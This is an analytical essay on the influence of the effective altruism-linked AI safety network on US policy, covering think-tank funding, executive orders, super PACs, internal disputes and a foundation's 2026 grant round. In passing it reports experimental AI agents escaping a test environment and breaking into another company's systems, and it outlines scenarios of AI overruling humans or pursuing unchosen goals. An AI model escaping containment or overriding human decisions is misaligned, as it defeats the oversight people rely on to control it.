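Policymakers in Washington have often listened to the founding network, but it has struggled to make its gains last. In 2023 its money paid the salaries of some congressional staff, and researchers at a think tank it funded helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. Donald Trump revoked that order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, and by September 2026 Trump's officials were attacking effective altruism by name. Meanwhile, AI became unpopular with voters, largely for reasons that had little to do with the network.

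### Paying for congressional staff

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a nonprofit pay the salary of someone working in a congressional office or a federal agency. The Horizon Institute for Public Service uses arrangements like this to place technology fellows in Washington. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became its first group of fellows.

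By October 2023 more than a dozen fellows were working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI developers, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

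Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies that the new laws would affect. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not steer fellows towards particular offices. Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that only partly supports Zwetsloot's account. According to the document, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also valued "ideological diversity".

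The article shows who paid whom, but it doesn't identify any provision that a fellow got into a bill. Some placements mattered less to AI policy than the list suggests. Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on a law to support chipmaking and research. Critics feared the fellows would help push through licensing, but it had not become law three years later.

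The programme may matter more for careers. Every fellow who had finished it was still working in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile written to attract donors. Zwetsloot said he hoped government would one day employ enough technical experts to make such fellowships unnecessary. Until then, a few million dollars can have a large effect, because few others offer Congress free staff who understand AI.

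### RAND and Biden's executive order

Open Philanthropy gave much more to think tanks than to Horizon. The largest recipient was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The figures below come from Bordelon, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) and a later grant record from Open Philanthropy (2024).

| Recipient | Grant | Date | Purpose |
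|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million | Before its 2019 launch | Starting the centre |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 | Further support |
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | First fellows |
| RAND | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10 million | May 2023 | Biosecurity |
| RAND | $10.5 million | October 2023 | Policy training, a China research centre and other projects |
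| RAND | $2.5 million | 2024 | Policy training and research |

CSET received about three quarters of this money, but RAND has attracted more criticism. Press reports usually put RAND's total for 2023 at just over $15 million. If the three grants are separate, as their dates and purposes suggest, the total was $26 million.

Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could decide how to spend all of it. He had founded CSET and then worked in Biden's White House, where he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help write AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes this as a way a donor's allies entered government, but acknowledges that the ties don't prove the donor dictated anyone's opinions. Its documents also show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary. Buchanan said that he had followed every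 ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped to write the executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October. The fullest list of evidence is in a 2024 letter from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, to Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive. Cruz cited Matheny's statement, days before the signing, that RAND had assisted with the drafting. He also cited Politico's finding that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests. A RAND spokesperson said the think tank had given initial recommendations for some provisions.

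Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had made to a Senate panel six weeks earlier. The overlap doesn't prove that his recommendations shaped the order, since someone already advising the White House might publicly recommend what he knew was in the draft. Cruz's letter is also partisan. In it, he accuses RAND of aiding a censorship campaign and wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies.

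RAND defended this as part of its job. A spokesman quoted in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) said that RAND researches important topics and shares its work with policymakers. He had earlier told Bordelon that strict rules stop any funder from influencing RAND's conclusions. But *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, reports that some RAND employees worried it had become a vehicle for putting the movement's ideas into policy.

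Sella Nevo, whose RAND centre Open Philanthropy helped to fund, told VentureBeat that Politico's "conspiratorial tone" frustrated him, because RAND had advised policymakers for decades. He said that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or known about it. He also said that their report on protecting model weights could not have inspired the order's rules on the subject, because companies had made similar promises to the White House months before. He acknowledged that his centre's work might have indirectly influenced other parts of the order. His denial covers only his own small centre and doesn't contradict what Politico reported about Alstott and others at RAND.

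Biden's order was probably the network's high point in Washington, but it didn't require licences for advanced AI, as Alstott had wanted. In April 2023 he had circulated a licensing plan, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan wasn't final.

### From repeal to "Americanism, not effective altruism"

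RAND warned in an April 2024 paper that a new president could overturn Biden's executive order on AI, and suggested that Congress consider more permanent laws. Congress didn't pass any, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration also rescinded a Biden-era rule restricting exports of advanced chips. Buchanan had helped design the restrictions, and Anthropic had urged the administration to keep them.

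Relations got worse in February 2026, when Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon (now called the Department of War), said he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In a post reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Department of War*, he accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to strong-arm the military. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes a narrower dispute over two uses of its models that the company wanted to exclude, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Civil liberties groups and arms control campaigners had objected to both for years, so a company could want these exclusions without being influenced by effective altruism.

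In May, Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's advisers were about to adopt many policies from the Biden era. Two weeks later, Trump had backed away from signing an AI executive order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played key roles in changing his mind. Nobody in the founding network has shown a comparable ability to stop an order this White House was ready to sign.

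The attacks became a campaign in September, just after Trump rejected an international slowdown of AI, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned might be necessary. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. A Department of War account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes Hegseth's remark alongside these statements, though he made it seven months earlier.

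Policy results are better evidence of the network's influence than the attacks on it, because governments also attack lobbies they fear. Since January 2025 the network's allies have lost the order, the chip rule and the argument over a slowdown. They have kept some influence at lower levels. Paul Christiano, for example, still advises the government's AI standards centre, though the administration can dismiss him.

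### Did effective altruists coordinate the call for a slowdown?

In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded, claimed to have evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), begins with the disclosure on 21 July that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a "kill switch", and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

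Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, and the Review traces both to effective altruism. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These are real ties. Others are much weaker:

- The Review notes that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but that fund had collapsed more than a year before Hedley joined Longview.
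- It links Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, to the movement through the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and is an odd place to look for a plot to slow it.
- It says that Lieu and Obernolte both accepted donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such totals come from employees and company committees.

The argument runs together four claims that need different evidence.

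| Claim | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Shared funding | Encode has a funder from the network; Guidelight's link runs through a leader's former job | Partly |
| Shared belief | Organisers and signatories say publicly that AI may advance too fast to control | Well |
| Coordination of the statement | Two nonprofits helped over a thousand people at rival companies to sign one text | Well, and the organisers disclosed it |
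| Coordination by effective altruists of the statement, the bills and the press coverage | Old ties and a sequence of dates | Poorly |

The dates fit other explanations at least as well. Obernolte was already circulating a draft of his bill in June, before the incident. On 9 July, twelve days before OpenAI's disclosure, Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) described a detailed plan for an international slowdown. Advocates who already wanted a slowdown used a frightening event to argue for it, as campaigners do after a mass shooting or an oil spill. To show a premeditated campaign, the Review would need evidence such as a message in which a funder planned the sequence, or a grant made to carry it out.

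The signatories also don't fit neatly into a single movement. The site counts 1,171 of them, and of the first 20 it displays, 12 work outside Anthropic, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, also signed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he and most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown that would still leave the pace much faster than today's.

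Commercial pressure could explain much of the agreement. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but not if they all slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain why company leaders wanted Washington's help. Sam Altman was among those discussing the need to slow down. Two directors with close ties to effective altruism had voted to dismiss him in 2023, so the movement's campaigns are unlikely to have won him over.

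To test the Review's claim properly, someone could check the signatories' careers for ties to the network and compare them with colleagues who didn't sign. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, shows 867 named signatories on the first day. The comparison would show whether effective altruists were unusually likely to sign, though even a large difference might reflect shared belief rather than coordination.

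### The 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. They spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The figures below also draw on Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

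| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Money raised | More than $125 million by February 2026 | More than $80 million by the end of June |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, $20 million by June |
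| New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Public First is the closest thing the founding network has to an electoral arm, though that description fits only loosely. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead its party committees. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to its main super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*), and other Anthropic staff also gave. Anthropic's own $20 million was a quarter of the $80 million. The nonprofit at the centre of the group doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rest came from effective altruists.

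Leading the Future isn't transparent either. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept analysis that found it routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic's and OpenAI's political money as part of a single industry effort worth over $180 million. Campaigners against money in politics care little that one company wants more regulation than the other.

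The New York race was the clearest test of what the money could achieve. Bores, a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, had nearly twice as much outside money supporting him as opposing him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future had opposed Bores, but his defeat did not give the nomination to an opponent of regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

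Both sides then became cautious. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Anthropic later gave money to Public First's nonprofit on the condition that none of it go to elections. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money crypto and AI groups spent on competitive races went to support losing candidates. Candidates Public First supported often lost too, so the results don't show that voters preferred the network's side.

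The advertisements are another reason not to read the results as a vote on AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One campaign praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

### Supporters the network didn't create

Many groups that want to restrain AI have their own money and members. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios can use AI. California unions sponsored a bill to stop employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2025. Members' dues pay for campaigns like these, and the unions care mainly about jobs and working conditions.

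Conservative populists showed their strength in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Steve Bannon, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove it, said it would leave children unprotected. Safety groups from the network had also lobbied against it, but they could not have won 99 votes by themselves.

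Child safety campaigners can make their case without a theory about future AI. In September 2025, parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides testified before a Senate committee. The Catholic Church became involved through its teaching on work and human dignity. Pope Leo XIV said in 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because AI was bringing another industrial revolution. Prager (2026) reported that Demand Progress, on the left, built a website to track Leading the Future's spending.

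Unions and churches would survive without effective altruist donors. Child safety charities rely more on foundations, so any claim that they are independent of the network would need checking against their accounts. The network can also bring these groups together. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence development until certain conditions were met. Its signatories included Bannon and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Neither needs the institute's money or approval, so their support shows that the institute can persuade outsiders, or at least find outsiders who already agree.

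Polls suggest that public concern doesn't depend on the network. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life. In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress.

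Fear of extinction is harder to separate from the network, which did more than anyone else to make the idea respectable. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Such answers are easy to give to a pollster and don't show that people vote on the issue. But hostility to AI seems to have grown after officials began attacking effective altruists, which is some evidence against the theory that the movement sustains the fear. Many people who worry about AI had probably never heard of the movement, and were more likely to have heard warnings from Altman or Amodei.

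The network still has people who can turn general alarm into a bill about frontier models. The unions, parents and opponents of data centres want different bills. Congress's new Democratic majority could satisfy many of its voters with laws on electricity prices, layoffs and chatbots for children, and leave the network's main concerns until another year.

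## Does the founding network still act as one group?

Members of the founding network no longer agree on what to do about AI. Some want to ban the development of more powerful models, some want laws to slow it down, and some are building the models. They still share donors, advisers and web forums, and many on every side believe advanced AI could kill a great many people.

These divisions matter because a group can hold many positions without controlling anything. Three people from the network on a five-seat board control it if they always vote together, but if each votes by tossing a coin, all three agree only a quarter of the time. Counting the network's seats and dollars as a single bloc therefore gives an upper limit on its power. The network's funders don't always act together. When Good Ventures stopped funding Lightcone Infrastructure in 2024, for example, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and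 Flourishing Fund (SFF) continued to fund it.

### Halt, regulate or build

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want an international agreement to halt AI development, because they think it makes little difference how careful the builder is. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that present methods do not give anyone reliable control over the goals an AI system ends up with. It argues that a system far more capable than people would then pursue goals nobody chose and would have no reason to keep people alive.

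David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canadian MPs that the AI race could be stopped, according to the record on openparliament.ca. People who work in AI often say it couldn't. Krueger said that if nobody in the world could get huge numbers of computer chips, or the energy to run them, the race could not continue "at anything like the current pace". That would be a large slowdown, but a permanent ban would need more.

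At least one sceptical effective altruist now accepts the case for halting AI development. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes going to a conference of the campaign group PauseAI and being surprised to find the group's strategy reasonable, including its nonviolence and its work towards a treaty.

Tallinn's stated priorities stop short of a ban. Manifund lists them as including speed limits, off-switches, certification for data centres and labelling requirements. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for AI companies that inspect one another, under independent supervision, for dangers such as a model escaping its test environment. The prize would make little sense unless the companies kept building AI. In its call for projects on human self-enhancement, a round that Tallinn pays for, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) warns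 that AI "could entirely replace the human species, and we don't want that". Tallinn also funds people who want to go further than he does, including MIRI, which received an SFF grant in 2025.

People who work inside the companies usually argue that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for careful people to be among the builders, where they can study the most capable models directly and show rivals that safeguards work. Krueger described the reasoning to MPs less flatteringly, as a mix of "If we don't do it, somebody else will" and the desire to make a lot of money.

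These camps have moved closer on one point. Dario Amodei now wants the law to slow the use of new models in AI research, and critics such as Olle Häggström object mainly that he wants far too little. They still disagree about whether a company that expects such dangers should train the next model at all.

### Hendrycks's case against utilitarianism

Dan Hendrycks objects to the movement's ethics. He runs the Center for AI Safety and, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, has a role at Elon Musk's AI company that pays $1 a year and comes with no shares. His essay, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), makes an argument in five steps:

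1. Total utilitarianism judges actions by how much wellbeing they produce, and gives humans no special weight.
2. AI systems may become sentient. They could greatly outnumber people and get more pleasure from the same amount of energy.
3. The theory would then favour giving them nearly all resources, even if humans suffered or died out.
4. Many people who shape AI at the leading companies hold this theory or lean towards it.
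5. If they had to choose between guaranteeing human survival and allowing vastly more wellbeing, some might gamble with survival.

Utilitarians have discussed this implication. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that describes a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. He compares the human share to a terrarium, though 0.01% of a galaxy with 100 billion stars is 10 million stars. A strict utilitarian could accept the compromise because it would reduce total wellbeing very little. Hendrycks replies more convincingly that nobody can control the future so precisely. In his example, the public votes to keep humans in charge, but a utilitarian who thinks AIs would decide better releases one that can overrule humans.

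Hendrycks's evidence about the people is much weaker. He points to marriages and a shared house among effective altruists and Anthropic staff, which show who knows whom but little about what they would do. He also cites Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because it will be fitter to survive. These are Critch's own guesses, and they cover the whole profession. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the individuals he names would endorse extinction.

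He nevertheless calls utilitarian influence an "insider threat" and suggests that the American government block it once AI can do most AI research. He doesn't explain how officials would identify a utilitarian, or why a government should have the power to bar people from jobs because of their moral philosophy.

Hendrycks proposes a theory called Eigenism in its place. A utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing with equal weights, while an Eigenist weights each being's wellbeing by how closely that being is connected to the person deciding. For instance, a parent who gave their own child a weight of 1 and a stranger 0.01 would help the child unless helping strangers did more than 100 times as much good.

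Effective altruists disagreed about the essay on their own forum. One post, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, called it "excellent" and said that the movement needed an answer to it. A commenter replied that unwelcome conclusions don't make a theory wrong, since impartiality would also have given slave owners unwelcome advice. Others worried that weighting by connection could justify favouring one's own sex or race.

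Hendrycks rejects the movement's ethics but is still alarmed about AI. He told TIME that an international arms race in military AI would have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. He can therefore agree with Yudkowsky about the danger, and with Tallinn's fund in not wanting AI to replace people, while opposing the philosophy that brought many of the network's members to the subject.

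### Real breaks and changes of label

*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published by eNCA, describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in effective altruism's early days who "now distances himself from the movement", but doesn't quote him. A photo caption goes further and says he "now denies any link". Such a denial would be hard to reconcile with his past, because he advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky.

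A disavowal made in 2026 is weak evidence of a change of mind. AFP reports that the New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and that a White House memo accused it of preferring "shrimp over families". Someone whose company needs good relations with Washington would have reason to drop the name even if they still agreed with all its ideas. Better evidence is whether the person still relies on the network for money or advice, and whether they now make different decisions.

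Amodei no longer depends on the network, but it isn't clear that his decisions have changed. He doesn't need its grants, and outsiders now hold most of the seats on Anthropic's Trust. But his brother-in-law Karnofsky works for him, and he still seems to share the network's worries. His proposals for slowing AI down would fit easily into its debates.

Hendrycks has attacked the movement's ethics far more explicitly than Amodei has in anything AFP reports. But his centre once relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's money, and it now advises the company that runs SFF's grant rounds.

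Breaks can also be temporary. Two years after Dustin Moskovitz cut off Lightcone Infrastructure, he joined the first round of its grant platform, Lightcone Commons, with a planned $5 million. Lightcone's standard fee on that amount would be about $150,000. The two now cooperate, but this doesn't mean that Moskovitz trusts Lightcone's judgement again, because funders on the platform can bring their own evaluators.

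Some people who still call themselves effective altruists reject what critics associate with the name. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", because global health had received much more money for many years. That may be true of the movement's whole history, but Coefficient Giving expected to spend about as much in 2026 on AI as on GiveWell's health programmes. Robinson's centre supports the movement but doesn't direct it, and neither does anyone else, so no one can order members to take a common position or expel those who refuse.

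### A loud minority or a single formation?

Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who attended an effective altruism conference in 2017, thinks outsiders mistake one part of the movement for all of it. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), she describes the people who think AI is more likely than not to wipe out humanity as a loud minority. Most of the AI safety people she knows work on narrower problems, such as cybersecurity or smuggled chips, and many would rather not be called "AI safety". She notes that William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, found Yudkowsky and Soares's book disappointing.

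Olvera goes further and suspects that many in the alarmed wing privately think extinction is less likely than they say, and "convey certainty to spur action". Her only evidence for this serious charge is conversations she has had. She also bases her picture of the field on her own circle, who are more likely than average to agree with her. But the interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* also revealed more disagreement than expected.

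A minority can also have more influence over funding than over opinion. MIRI's leaders held a third of the seats on SFF's Main Track panel in 2025, and current or former MIRI people are a fifth of the evaluators on Lightcone Commons. These shares are far from control, but where one convinced evaluator can be enough to get a project funded, they may sustain an unpopular position.

Venkatesh Rao, a writer whose readership has overlapped with the rationalists' for nearly 20 years, takes the opposite view to Olvera's. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) groups philanthropy, rationalism, existential-risk research, AI safety and parts of the AI industry into one "EA formation", which includes anyone shaped by its ideas and methods, whatever they call themselves. Rao complains that these people are good at expressing doubt within a model, for example by lowering a probability from 80% to 60%, but bad at doubting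 the model itself. He says they rarely consider that people from another moral tradition could see something their method can't represent.

Rao's definition fits Hendrycks surprisingly well. He rejects utilitarianism, but his alternative is another formal theory with different weights, and he gives a percentage for the chance that the world will end. The definition identifies a real similarity that a search for self-described effective altruists would miss.

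Rao's definition is much less useful for measuring power. It places Yudkowsky and Amodei in the same formation, although Yudkowsky wants to stop the work that Amodei's company does, so membership in it doesn't show that people act together. The definition can help to explain shared blind spots, because grantmakers who reason alike may turn down the same unfamiliar proposal without discussing it.

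They also keep talking in the same places, so even people with opposing goals can take their questions from the same events. Chen wrote his questions about AI safety grantmaking for a strategy summit in October 2026, then posted them on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for a "Funding Strategy Week".

### The dispute over SFF's 2026 round

People who share donors and forums disagreed in SFF's main round for 2026. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, received about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before.

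One of the round's part-time evaluators described its problems in a LessWrong post, *SFF is very suboptimal*, before SFF had announced any results. Most of the complaints were practical. The software lost notes, the workload was heavier than promised, and applicants waited five months for a decision. The one political complaint was that SFF had tried "confusing policies" on eligibility, some of them meant to avoid funding a large share of "advocacy" projects. The evaluator thought this wasted time and risked missing good grants.

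A second evaluator endorsed the criticism but agreed to SFF's suggestion to wait until it had a final policy in September before writing about the matter that concerned the evaluator most. The evaluator didn't identify the matter, so it may not have been advocacy. SFC corrected several details about the software and the workload in the comments, and offered to help restore the lost notes.

Manifund reports that SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged delays and "backlash from some Evaluators" on 9 September. SFC had declined to advance some applications that evaluators recommended. It said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would predictably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

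Few people would object to the rule on violence. The rule on public debate is harder to apply neutrally, because people campaigning for a ban are much more likely to break it than researchers studying how neural networks work. Tallinn favours strict laws on AI, but the rule could still filter out some of the people campaigning for them. Without a list of the applications SFC blocked, outsiders can't tell whether the rule affected one side more than another.

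According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC had also sought advice from outside organisations that it had recommended for funding or worked with before. It asked them to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 proposals, about a sixth of the applications. Early messages to evaluators described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. SFC now says the panel never had that power, and Ashkie took responsibility for the confusion.

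Only four of the panel's nine members let SFC name them: the Center for AI Safety, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank. SFC usually tells evaluators how many members supported or opposed a grant, but not how each voted. Secrecy lets members speak freely about groups they know well. It also lets an organisation advise against a competitor's grant without the competitor finding out, which is a real risk because SFC prefers advisers who work on the same problems.

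Hendrycks's centre joined this panel in the same year that he published an essay attacking the movement's ethics. SFC's account of the panel has the same date as the essay. Evidently neither side thought a dispute about utilitarianism ruled out working together on grants.

SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. Three days later it withdrew the one for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong. In a notice quoted by Manifund, SFF said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth kept an earlier, faster grant that SFF had already paid, but the funders would not pay the rest. The quoted notice doesn't identify the statements, so it doesn't show whether the dispute was about conduct or opinions.

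Nobody in this round had the whole network's support. Evaluators recommended grants that SFC refused to handle, and one evaluator criticised the process on a forum that SFC's staff and donors read. A commenter couldn't recall another case of a foundation's grantmaker publicly explaining why the foundation was doing a poor job. But the evaluators could only advise and complain, while SFC could decline a grant and the donors could refuse to pay for it.

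The critical evaluator hoped that SFF's funders would switch to the new platform Oliver Habryka was about to launch. The operators of Lightcone Commons say they build tools that help people coordinate "even in the presence of strong disagreement". Applicants whom SFF turns down can be considered by different evaluators at Lightcone Commons, but Tallinn and Moskovitz, who fund SFF's main round, are also among the platform's funders. This second review may soon matter more, because SFC expects to decline more AI grants if AI causes more chaos.
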